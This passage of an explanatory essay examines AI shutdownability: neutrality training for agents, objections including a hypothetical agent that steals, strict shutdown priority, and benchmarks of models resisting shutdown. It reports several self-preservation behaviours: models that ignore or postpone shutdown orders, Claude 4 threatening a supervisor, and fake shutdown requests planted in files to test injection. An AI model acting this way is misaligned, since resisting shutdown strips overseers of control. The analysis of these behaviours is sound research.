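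Neutral agents also violate Independence, a standard condition of expected utility theory, and money pumps exist for that too. Thornley argues that changing its own preferences would be difficult for an agent and take substantial resources, and that a neutral agent would use as few resources as possible, with none added to hide the change. That would make the change easier to detect. Unlike the planning reply, though, this is a prediction about future agents rather than a proof that they could avoid the problem.

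### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues tested a training method on simple agents in gridworlds, small grids of squares on which an agent moves around and collects coins. In one, the agent has four steps unless it presses a button that gives it four more. It can collect a coin worth 2 in the short run, or one worth 3 in the long run. They measure two things:

Usefulness = Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) × E(*C* | *L* = *l*) / max E(*C* | *L* = *l*)

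Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) log₂ Pr(*L* = *l*)

Here *L* is the length of the run, *C* is the value of the coins collected, and each sum covers all possible lengths. Usefulness is the fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality is the entropy of the run lengths, which measures how unpredictable they are, in bits. An agent that presses the button 90% of the time and always collects the best coin has a Usefulness of 1 but a Neutrality of only about 0.47. An agent that presses the button half the time can score 1 on both.

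To produce such agents, the researchers use a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent plays a series of runs in the same gridworld and can't tell which run it is in. In run *i*, a coin worth *c* earns

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, *N* is how many earlier runs in the series had the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent's first run was long. A second long run multiplies its rewards by about 0.95, and a short one by about 1.05. It would do best to alternate, but it can't remember what it did before, so it does best by choosing each length at random half the time. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises this reward over a series of two or more runs gets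 the highest possible scores for Usefulness and Neutrality.

The agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and they didn't need many more runs than agents with an ordinary reward. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, extended the method to neural networks. In new gridworlds, two kinds of network agent both scored 0.74 for Usefulness, and they scored 0.75 and 0.77 for Neutrality. They scored 11% and 18% higher for Usefulness than agents with an ordinary reward.

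Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models on 2,048 written scenarios, each offering a choice between a good and a bad short trajectory and a good and a bad long one. They then tested the models on a different kind of choice, in which a model could make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so raised its average score but lowered its score for every given time of shutdown, so a neutral agent would never do it.

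| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality on scenarios like those in training | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Average chance of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Scenarios in which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training carried over to a kind of choice the models hadn't practised, which is encouraging, but a chance of 30% or 23% is still far from zero. The Llama model also became reluctant to delay shutdown when delay was better for every time of shutdown, so it may have learned to avoid such options in general rather than to be neutral. Both models are small and chose from lists of options in written scenarios. An agent with a long task and real access to its own controls might behave differently.

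### How much performance neutrality gives up

Thorstad objects that Usefulness leaves out part of what makes an agent useful. It compares an agent only with others whose runs are the same length, so an agent's score doesn't drop if it stops early when it could have done more. Suppose a short run allows one coin and a long run allows 1,001. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 1,001. A neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 501 on average, yet both score 1 for Usefulness. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long run. With only two lengths, the neutral agent never loses more than half the coins, but with ten lengths and nearly all the coins in the longest, it loses about nine tenths.

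Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning. They chose it because an agent that always preferred the longer run might resist shutdown. Thornley's theory also supports the reply that real-world agents face changes in odds and don't choose their lifespans by coin flip. A neutral+ agent would make long-term investments without this randomness.

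This reply removes the loss in Thorstad's example, but Thornley describes another case with a similar loss. An agent can earn $1 for its user legally or steal $2. Either way, it will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Theft makes early shutdown 99% likely, and honest work makes it 1% likely. Whether shutdown comes early or late, stealing gives the user a dollar more, so a neutral agent steals. On average, the user gets $3 instead of $100. Increasing the later $100 payment can again make the loss as large as one likes.

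Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay, so you shouldn't pay. The argument is bad because not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent has to ignore this kind of effect, because an agent that considered how its behaviour affects its chance of shutdown would have a reason to resist. So a neutral agent that doesn't otherwise mind being rude has no reason to be polite to users who might switch it off.

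Thornley accepts that this is a disadvantage but thinks it is limited, because the agent lets people shut it down after it steals, and they can then retrain it to dislike stealing. If theft is worth 0 to the agent instead of 2, honest work is better no matter when shutdown comes, and the agent chooses it. Only the lack of preference about shutdown would have to be right on the first attempt, and developers could correct other mistakes afterwards. This assumes they notice the bad choice in time, the harm is reversible, and retraining doesn't damage the agent's neutrality.

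Developers can therefore make a neutral agent more useful by improving its preferences about everything except when it shuts down, but they can't make it value its own continued operation without giving up neutrality. How much this limit reduces the agent's usefulness in practice depends on how often a useful agent's actions change its chance of early shutdown, which the gridworlds don't show. Thorstad argues that whether the safety tax is worth accepting also depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without neutrality training.

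Neutrality has a stranger weakness, which Soares and colleagues called managing the news. Suppose an agent will soon learn whether its next job pays $0 or $3. It expects shutdown to come late if the job pays nothing and probably early if it pays $3. Before it learns which, it could build a robot that prevents early shutdown only if the job pays $3. The robot wouldn't improve the average result when shutdown comes early, but late shutdown would coincide with the $3 job more often. In Thornley's example, this raises the average result for late shutdown from 2.5 to about 3.3, and a neutral agent builds the robot if it costs nothing. If the robot costs $1, a neutral+ agent doesn't build it. Once the agent knows what the job pays, it no longer has a reason to pay for resistance. Developers can reduce this risk by making agents give up more reward to commit themselves in advance.

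### Giving shutdown commands strict priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes another design, in which the agent's preference about shutdown depends on what the person has said. Soares and colleagues showed that a fixed reward for shutting down usually gives an agent a reason to cause or prevent shutdown, so this design rewards shutting down only when someone has ordered it. But if obeying is worth 100 points, the agent will still disobey for a task worth 101.

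Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, which means that enough small gains always add up to more than any large one. The paper drops this property by ranking outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. The agent first compares how well two options obey the shutdown command, and considers the task only if they tie.

This strict priority causes a problem when outcomes are uncertain. If one option makes obedience 99.9999% likely and another makes it 99.9998% likely, the agent must choose the first, however much of its task it has to abandon. A designer could tell it to treat tiny differences as ties, but then it would again trade a small chance of disobedience for other gains. The paper also acknowledges that agents would find it hard to learn from preference data that what people want depends on what they have just said. Better training data might help with that, but it would not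 resolve the conflict between strict priority and getting work done under uncertainty.

### How current models respond to shutdown

Clearer instructions reduced resistance in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment with math problems, but unevenly. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt, which developers write and which normally takes precedence over what users say, than when it was in the user's message. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply, and also by explaining that a more capable model would replace the one being shut down.

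*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that uses more varied work. It inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and measured how seven models responded. The recordings came from two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real conversations between developers and coding assistants. There were six kinds of request, such as a direct order to stop, a warning that the budget was nearly spent and an announcement of an emergency elsewhere. Each was inserted at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for 63,000 tests across the seven models. Models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the authorised operator.

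With the signature check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on the developer conversations. No model complied in every test across all three. In a smaller set of runs without the check, most models did considerably worse. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files and other data that the models read while working. The right response to these was to carry on. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

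| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

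Some refusals may therefore be sensible caution. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests but nearly all of the fake ones, and it always stopped when it could check. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked obedient without the check, but anyone able to plant a file could have stopped it most of the time. A signature check is fairly simple to build, and it greatly reduced the conflict between obeying operators and ignoring impostors for most of these models. The runs with and without the check also differed in other ways, such as how many points in each recording they tested, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

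On the developer conversations, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown but asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. When warned about its budget, the same model took the order to stop as a reason to hurry. Other models kept working without giving a reason. Biyani and colleagues point out that the reasons a model states may not be the real causes of its behaviour.

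The test measures whether a model stops when told to, which is only the first of Thornley's three requirements. The models responded to a recorded history, and on the two benchmarks the researchers did not carry out the models' commands. A model that failed to comply usually just continued its task rather than disabling a switch or deceiving an operator. A model could therefore pass this test and still try to prevent a shutdown it learned of in advance, as Claude 4 did when it threatened its supervisor.

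## Dividing the difficulty between fixed facts and effort: the comparison with heritability

Better instructions, signature checks and neutrality training all changed how models responded to shutdown, but none of them could change Thornley's theorems. How hard it is to build a shutdownable agent therefore depends on both fixed facts and effort, as does the rest of alignment. This raises the question of proportions, which might be answered with a claim such as "60% of the difficulty is fixed and 40% comes from not trying hard enough". In genetics, heritability looks like the answer to a similar question about genes and upbringing, but scientists and philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what it means. No known published work applies their dispute to alignment difficulty, so the parallels with alignment have not faced the criticism that the genetics has.

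### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that goes with genetic variation. Statisticians measure variation by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a gardener grows two varieties of a plant, each in two soils, with these heights in centimetres:

| | Poor soil | Good soil |
|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 40 | 60 |
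| Variety B | 50 | 70 |

The mean height is 55 cm and the variance is 125. The varieties average 50 and 60, each 5 cm from the mean, which gives a genetic variance of 25. The soils average 45 and 65, each 10 cm from the mean, which gives an environmental variance of 100. The two add up to 125, so the heritability of height among these plants is 25/125, or 20%.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* explains, real traits seldom divide so neatly, and the formula needs two more terms:

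V(trait) = V(genes) + V(environment) + V(interaction) + 2 × Cov(genes, environment)

Interaction is the variation left over when a change of environment affects some genotypes (genetic types) more than others. If good soil raised variety B to 90 cm and variety A only to 60, no single figure for "the effect of good soil" would fit both. The covariance is positive when genes and environments that favour the same trait tend to occur together. For example, plants with genes for tallness might send their roots into richer soil, which would make heights vary more. If those plants tended to end up in poor soil, heights would vary less.

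Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing twins, because they cannot raise cloned people in swapped homes. Identical twins share practically all their genes and fraternal twins about half. Suppose the heights of identical twins have a correlation of 0.95 and those of fraternal twins 0.55. A standard formula doubles the difference to get a heritability of 80%. It assigns 15% of the variance to the surroundings that twins share and 5% to everything else. The formula is named after Douglas Falconer, who rejected it because it ignores genes whose effects don't simply add up. Researchers can calculate heritability this way without knowing which genes matter or how.

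### Fingers, earrings and a treatable disease

The psychologist Arthur Jensen made the dispute politically heated in 1969 by arguing that IQ scores were highly heritable and that the gap in average scores between black and white Americans was therefore probably partly genetic. *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, revived the argument. Block (1995), in *How heritability misleads about race*, replied that the argument relies on confusing genetic determination with heritability. A trait is genetically determined if genes cause it and it develops in any normal environment, whereas heritability concerns only what causes the differences between individuals.

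A trait can be genetically determined and still have low heritability. Genes give almost everyone five fingers on each hand, but most people with fewer lost fingers in accidents or had problems in the womb, some of them caused by the drug thalidomide. Genes account for little of that variation, so the heritability of finger number is almost certainly very low. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable, even though it wasn't genetically determined, because the difference between wearers and non-wearers matched a difference in chromosomes.

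A heritable trait can still be easy to change. People with phenylketonuria (PKU) inherit an inability to process phenylalanine, a component of many foods. An ordinary diet damages their brains, but a diet low in phenylalanine prevents the damage. In a population where everybody ate ordinary food, the difference between children with this damage and children without it would be entirely genetic. The geneticist Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of his 1974 paper, points out that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0 and still change completely after a simple change in the environment, since otherwise inborn errors of metabolism would be incurable.

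Some facts about alignment resemble finger number. Every training method must favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. Every project faces this, so it can't explain why one project succeeds and another fails, although it may be a large part of the work in both. Other facts resemble PKU. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it misbehave widely, and that tendency is a fixed fact about the model, the method and the data. But the broad misbehaviour disappeared from ordinary tests when the users in the training examples asked for the insecure code for teaching. Block, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, observes that as knowledge grows, people stop saying that genes determine an illness and say instead that genes determine a tendency to develop it in certain environments. Similarly, "this method produces misaligned models" becomes a claim about what the method does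 under stated conditions, some of which developers can choose.

### Why a product has no parts

Lewontin says that if two people build a wall and both lay bricks, we can measure each one's contribution by counting bricks. If one of them only makes the mortar while the other does all the laying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would be an absurd way to divide the credit. It is just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

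Some questions about how much each cause contributed to an effect have answers. Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question has an answer in classical physics, which has one law for the gravitational force and another for the electrical force, and the two forces add. Height has no such pair of laws for genes and food, since neither produces any growth without the other. In the same way, nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length and how much to its width.

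Progress on alignment may be more like the rectangle than the particle. Let *E* be the amount of effort people make by some date and let *F* be the progress that the fixed facts allow for each unit of effort. Suppose each is 1 or 3 with equal chance, independently of the other, and progress is *F* × *E*:

| | Effort 1 | Effort 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable facts (*F* = 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Favourable facts (*F* = 3) | 3 | 9 |

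In the bottom right cell, progress is 9. If the facts had been unfavourable with the same effort, progress would have been 3, a loss of 6. If effort had been low with the same facts, progress would also have been 3. Crediting each factor with what would be lost without it therefore gives 12 points of credit for 9 points of progress.

Analysis of variance, the statistical method behind heritability, avoids this by measuring differences between cases. Here the mean is 4 and the variance is 9. Progress averages 2 under unfavourable facts and 6 under favourable ones, so the variance associated with *F* is 4. By symmetry, the variance associated with effort is 4. Adding the separate effects would predict 0, 4, 4 and 8 for the four cells, but the actual figures are 1, 3, 3 and 9. The differences between the predicted and actual figures have a variance of 1, which is the interaction. The shares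 are therefore 4/9 for fixed facts, 4/9 for effort and 1/9 for interaction.

These answers are correct, but they answer a new question. Lewontin complains that researchers replaced the trait with its deviation from the mean "almost without noticing it". But R. A. Fisher, who developed the analysis of variance, was already warning in a 1918 paper against "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'" that blur the difference between an individual and a population (quoted in Bourrat 2022). Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, says it is widely accepted that in a single case neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit, even if one accounts for more of the variation across a population.

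The shares also depend on the scale of measurement. If we count progress in doublings, the doublings in *F* and *E* add up to the doublings in *F* × *E*, so the interaction vanishes and each factor has a share of exactly one half. Two people could therefore agree about every cell in the table and still report different shares, because one measures alignment difficulty in years of work and the other in powers of ten.

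Lewontin allows that the analysis does recover how causes work in one case, when their effects simply add. The gardener's plants were such a case, because good soil added 20 cm to either variety. Evidence about real organisms is harder to get, but he plots the survival of fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures. A few types did badly at all three, but most did better at some temperatures than at others, and their lines on the plot crossed. The difficulties of some parts of alignment may simply add. For example, guarding a model's weights against theft and writing a set of tests are largely separate jobs, and a manager could count the hours for each. The difficulty of learning to train against scheming probably can't be divided this way, because how much a given amount of research achieves depends on the tendencies of the training method.

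### Shares that move while the facts stay still

Another mistake is to infer that a difference between groups is genetic because the trait is highly heritable within each group. Lewontin illustrated this in 1970 with a bag of ordinary seed corn, in an example that Block retells. A grower plants one handful in a uniform, well-balanced nutrient solution and another in a uniformly poor one. Within each group, the plants vary in height only because their genes differ, so the heritability of height is 100% in both. But the second group is stunted entirely because of the poor solution.

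Two AI companies could repeat this experiment by accident. Suppose each gives all its projects the same safety budget, and the projects within a company differ only in their training method. Within each company, training method would then explain all the variation in how well the finished models behave, and effort would explain none of it. But if the second company's budget is a tenth of the first's, its models may all behave worse purely for lack of effort.

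The same thing happens in the model of progress if effort is always 1. Progress is then 1 or 3 depending only on *F*, so fixed facts account for 100% of the variation, although tripling the effort would triple progress. If effort is 1 or 9 instead of 1 or 3, the share for fixed facts falls from 44% to 24%, even though *F* has the same two values. Effort then accounts for 61% and the interaction for 15%. The measured split between architecture and optimiser in small networks also shifted with the amount of training data.

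Removing a source of variation can increase the total. For this reason, Lewontin rejects a reading he attributes to Jensen, that the environmental share is at least the amount by which variation would shrink if everyone had the same environment. In the model, when effort is held at 4, progress is either 4 or 12, with a variance of 16, compared with 9 when effort varied between 1 and 3. The variance rises because more effort widens the gap in progress between favourable and unfavourable facts.

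Lewontin recommends studying the norm of reaction, a table or graph that gives the trait each genotype would develop in each environment. For alignment, this would be a table of the outcome for each possible state of the fixed facts and each level of effort. Suppose there are two possibilities for how a training method works. In A, the method is moderately dangerous and extra safety work does little. In B, it is more dangerous at first, but extra work nearly removes the danger. The risk of disaster might be:

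| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 10% |

If the two levels of effort are equally likely, A and B both average 35%, so the fixed fact accounts for none of the variation in risk. Effort accounts for 69% and the interaction between the two for 31%. If effort is always low, the fixed fact accounts for all of the variation. Yet in both situations the fact changes the risk by 20 percentage points at any given level of effort. B is riskier than A for a hurried developer and safer for a diligent one, so neither is harder at every level of effort.

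Heritability changes when environments change. Block reports estimates for IQ of under 20% in infancy, about 30% in childhood and 50% in adolescence. One explanation he considers is that adults in industrial countries live in more similar surroundings than children do. Something similar could happen in alignment if a regulator made every company follow the same good practices. Effort would then vary less, and the share of the variation associated with fixed facts would probably rise even as the risk fell. In a population of clones raised in different homes, heritability is zero. Similarly, if every company built its products on the same model, facts about how that model was trained would account for none of the differences between products, however much trouble they caused everyone.

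Block advises people who want to know the effect of a new environment to ignore heritability and try the environment. Developers can follow this advice with small models, as in the inoculation experiments. With the most capable systems, a trial that goes badly might be the disaster developers wanted to avoid, so they have to extrapolate the table from weaker systems.

### Facts that act through people's decisions

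Christopher Jencks and his colleagues imagined in 1972 a society that regularly beats red-haired children over the head. Identical twins would tend to resemble each other in IQ, because both or neither would have red hair. The beatings would therefore increase the heritability of IQ, although the obvious remedy is to stop beating children. Block calls such effects indirect heritability. The usual methods count a difference as genetic if a genetic difference appears anywhere in the chain of causes, even if a social practice is just as necessary. Block adds that researchers often can't separate direct effects from indirect ones, because nobody knows enough about how environments affect IQ.

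A company might produce the same pattern without noticing. Suppose some training methods yield models that write out their reasoning legibly and others don't. The company's monitoring team reads the reasoning where it can, and the company releases the illegible models with no monitoring. Accidents would then correlate with the training method, and an analyst would classify them under fixed facts. The illegibility may well be a fixed result of the method, but releasing those models unmonitored is a policy choice.

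Decisions can also make facts and effort vary together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from William Dickens and James Flynn. Tall, athletic children tend to get more basketball practice, so identical twins raised apart may both become good players because their height got them both extra practice. In the same way, a training method that looks slightly safer than its rivals could attract most of the researchers and money. Ten years later it might be much safer, partly because of the attention it had received.

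Effort may also depend on how favourable the facts are. In the *F* × *E* model, suppose people always make an effort of 3 when the facts are unfavourable and 1 when they are favourable. Progress is then always 3, so there is no variance to divide, although changing either factor alone would have changed the result. If bad news instead discourages people, so that effort is 1 when the facts are unfavourable and 3 when they are favourable, progress is 1 or 9, with a variance of 16. *F* and *E* then always move together, so we cannot separate their effects using the record.

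Even if we could separate out the share of the difficulty due to effort, we would still not know what to change. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples for blurring effects with measurable factors. A farmer who knows that yields differ between two fields still has to find out whether the cause is rainfall, soil or pests. Likewise, if we found that alignment went better at some companies than at others, we would still not know whether money, deadlines or the skill of a few people made the difference.

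### What can be said for the numbers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology agree with Lewontin. The most forceful dissenter is Neven Sesardic, who in 2005 accused his fellow philosophers of having "hastily accepted" arguments with "only superficial plausibility". The encyclopedia describes his book as a polemic that repeats earlier views such as Jensen's, but acknowledges that part of the disagreement is empirical, because interaction and covariance might be large or small for any given trait. We can draw a graph with crossing lines without knowing whether the lines for real traits cross. However, a long-running study by Avshalom Caspi and Terrie Moffitt did find interactions between genes and environment in antisocial behaviour.

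Defenders have also argued that heritability is evidence even where it isn't proof. Jensen replied to the seed-corn example that high heritability within two groups makes a genetic difference between them more probable. Block accepts for the sake of argument that someone who knew nothing else might guess this way, but he thinks people know far too much for the guess to be worth anything. Average IQ in the Netherlands rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982, too fast for the change to be genetic, so environments can produce gaps larger than the one Jensen wanted to explain. Black Americans also live with disadvantages whose full effect nobody can measure. Block also argues that indirect effects undermine the guess even for someone who knew nothing else, because researchers don't know that the measured heritability reflects any genes for IQ.

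The evidential argument is stronger when the new situation resembles the old ones. Breeders rely on this resemblance. If a farmer breeds only from plants that are on average 10 cm taller than the rest, and 40% of the variance in height comes from genes whose effects add up, the next generation should be about 4 cm taller. Lewontin considers this kind of prediction a legitimate use of the method. Variance shares for alignment could similarly help predict the effects of small changes, such as a company raising its safety budget from 5% to 6% of its spending. But some proposals for reducing AI risk, such as a worldwide pause, involve far larger changes, and shares estimated from present practice are of little use for predicting their effects.

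Some defenders want to keep the causal reading but make it more precise. *Heritability, causal influence and locality* interprets heritability as a measure of one kind of causal influence. Lewontin saw that the number holds only locally, and the paper attributes this at least partly to an unstable relationship between genotype or environment and trait. In a second paper, Northcott argues instead that analysis of variance is ill-suited to measuring causal strength and proposes a different measure.

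Omri Tal's *From heritability to probability* (2009) defends a more modest claim about single cases, and alignment is also a single case. Tal treats the question of how much of a person's height comes from genes as unanswerable, but he thinks one can sensibly ask whether the person's genes pushed their height further from the average than their environment did. If the trait follows a bell curve, and genes and environment neither interact nor correlate, the probability that genes had the larger effect depends on the heritability and the person's height. For a randomly chosen person, it depends only on the heritability. It is 50% when the heritability is one half, and about 70% when the heritability is 80%, because the typical spread of genetic effects is then twice that of environmental effects.

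A forecaster could make the same calculation about alignment, at least on a scale of doublings. If fixed facts accounted for 80% of the variance in her forecast, she could be about 70% confident that they would explain more of the gap between the result and her expectations than effort would. But the calculation requires Tal's conditions, and one of them fails if people work harder when they learn that a problem is hard.

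### One world and many credences

Heritability is a property of a population. Block says it makes no sense to ask for the heritability of one person's IQ. Researchers could find a real population for some questions about alignment, such as a thousand training runs or fifty companies. The question that worries people most, whether humanity will succeed in aligning very capable systems, has no population because there is only one world, with one outcome.

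One can still calculate a variance share by replacing the population with possibilities, each weighted by a person's credence in it. Let *Y* be 1 if misaligned AI causes a disaster and 0 if it doesn't, and let *F* be the fixed facts, which are settled but unknown. The share of her uncertainty that goes with the fixed facts is

Var(E[*Y* | *F*]) / Var(*Y*)

where E[*Y* | *F*] is the probability she would give to disaster if she learned *F*, and Var is the variance over her present credences. Suppose she now puts the risk at 30%. She thinks that there is a 20% chance that learning *F* would move her to 90%, and an 80% chance that it would move her to 15%. These average to 30%, as they should, since (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.15) = 0.3. The calculation is then:

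1. The variance of *Y* is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
2. The variance of the probability she would end up with is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.3)² = 0.072 + 0.018 = 0.09.
3. The share is 0.09/0.21, or about 43%.

The 43% is how much her expected forecasting error would fall if she learned the fixed facts, *F*. A common measure of that error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). At 30%, her expected error is 0.21. If she learned *F* before answering, it would be 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.1275 = 0.12, which is 43% lower.

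The other 57% is the uncertainty she would still have after learning *F*. It includes luck and everything else that *F* leaves open, as well as how hard people will try, so it isn't the share due to effort. Her credences about effort also affect the 43%, because she averages over them to work out what she would believe on learning *F*. If she considered a worldwide pause impossible and then came to think it likely, both the 90% and the 15% might change, and the share with them. So the share depends on the stated set of options, as the word "fixed" does.

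The order in which she learns about facts and effort can affect how much uncertainty each removes. In the *F* × *E* model, learning *F* first removes 4/9 of the variance. Learning *F* after effort removes 5/9 on average, because it also resolves the interaction between them. So when two factors multiply, no single number measures how much of the uncertainty is due to the facts.

Two people can also agree about the risk but disagree widely about the share that goes with fixed facts. Suppose a second forecaster gives the same 30% but thinks that learning *F* would move him to 25% or 35%, with equal chance. For him, that share is about 1%. He thinks the outcome depends on what people do or on chance, while the first forecaster thinks that a large part of it is already settled. Published estimates of AI risk are usually a single percentage, which doesn't distinguish these two views.

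### A share of uncertainty and a share of difficulty

The variance over credences leaves out everything that people already know. Suppose a proved theorem forces developers to spend 1,000 researcher-years on some precaution, and an unknown fact about training will add either 0 or 200 researcher-years, with equal chance. The total is 1,000 or 1,200. The unknown fact accounts for all the variance and the theorem for none, although the theorem is responsible for at least five sixths of the work. (The work here can be divided into parts because the two amounts add, unlike *F* and *E*, which multiply.) The theorem is like the gene that gives almost everyone five fingers. It is the same in every possibility that anyone still takes seriously, so it can't explain a difference between them.

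Unknowns about a theorem can still account for part of a person's uncertainty about difficulty. The proofs of Thornley's theorems contribute nothing to that uncertainty once the person has checked them. But how much patience a useful agent needs, and so how much the theorems matter in practice, is still unknown and can contribute a good deal. An unproved conjecture can contribute too. Whether asynchronous computers could reach agreement contributed to Lynch's uncertainty until she and her colleagues found their proof, though the proof did not change how hard the engineers' problem was.

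Learning a fixed fact can therefore reduce its share to zero while showing how important it is. If the first forecaster learns that *F* is of the bad kind, her estimate of the risk rises from 30% to 90%, and fixed facts account for none of her remaining uncertainty. Reading that zero share as a measure of difficulty would wrongly suggest that fixed facts no longer matter.

A high share doesn't mean that effort is useless. PKU shows this for genes, and the same is true of the forecaster's estimates for alignment. Her 90% and 15% assume the efforts she expects people to make. Suppose a much larger programme of work, which she had not thought anyone would pay for, would reduce the risk to 20% under bad facts and 5% under good ones. The overall risk would fall from 30% to 8%, and the share that goes with fixed facts would fall from 43% to about 5%. A different programme might help mainly where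 the facts were already good, reducing the risk to 80% under bad facts and 1% under good ones. The overall risk would then fall to about 17%, but the share would rise to 71%. Because the share can rise or fall as the risk falls, a government could rank the two programmes only by comparing the risks themselves.

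## What effort can achieve against a fixed but unknown difficulty

To compare the risks under two programmes of work, a government needs some idea of what extra effort achieves when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Effort can help even when the difficulty is fixed. Suppose a safe has one combination out of 10,000. Trying numbers doesn't change the combination, but each new number tried raises the chance that the safe is open by the end of the day. Effort is futile only if nobody will ever try the right number. People know how many combinations the safe could have, but they often don't know the size of a research problem to within a factor of ten.

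### Equal gains from each doubling

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford, proposed a way to reason about such problems in 2014, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He gives each problem a threshold *D*. People solve the problem once they have spent *D* units of resources on it, and not before. *D* is a fixed fact, but someone who has no idea of its order of magnitude might think it as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. Their credence is then log-uniform, meaning spread evenly over a logarithmic scale. If *D* lies between *x* and *y*, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is

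log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

Suppose alignment takes somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, with each of the four orders of magnitude equally likely. The chance of success is then 25% after 100 researcher-years, 50% after 1,000 and 75% after 10,000. Each doubling of effort adds log 2 / log 10,000, or about 7.5 percentage points. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years therefore helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, with a hundredth of the added work, so an extra researcher-year usually helps more on a neglected problem.

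If 1,000 researcher-years pass without a solution, *D* must lie in the upper half of the range, and the next doubling has a 15% chance of success instead of 7.5%. Failure improves the prospects of the next step because the model assumes that 100,000 researcher-years will certainly be enough. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that some problems are impossible, and suggested multiplying the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists. If that probability starts at 80%, it falls to 67% after 1,000 researcher-years without a solution, and the next doubling has a 10% chance of success.

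Cotton-Barratt called the flat distribution crude. It is wrong, for example, if part of the job is routine work of known size. If any solution needs 1,000 researcher-years of testing, the first 999 won't produce one. A doubling of effort also counts only if the extra researchers do the kind of work the solution requires.

When an approach fails, it can be hard to tell whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard. Wu (2026), *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a solver who faces this uncertainty while dividing a fixed budget of effort among approaches of unknown quality. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an approach is bad and, independently, a 50% chance that the problem is hard. A good approach has a 50% chance of succeeding within a year on an easy problem and a 5% chance on a hard one, and a bad approach never succeeds. After one failed year, the chance that the approach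 is bad rises to 58%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises to 57%. The failure therefore makes every other approach look somewhat less promising too.

### When success is already unlikely

Yudkowsky prefers to measure progress in log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Adding one unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, with very different results depending on the starting point:

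| Chance of success before | After one more unit of log-odds | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |

This S-shaped logistic curve also fits a fixed difficulty. Suppose solving alignment takes research above a fixed threshold of quality, and luck scatters the actual quality around an average, following the bell-shaped logistic distribution. Raising the average by a given amount then has the same effect on the log-odds of success wherever the threshold is. The threshold determines where on the curve people start, and effort moves them along it.

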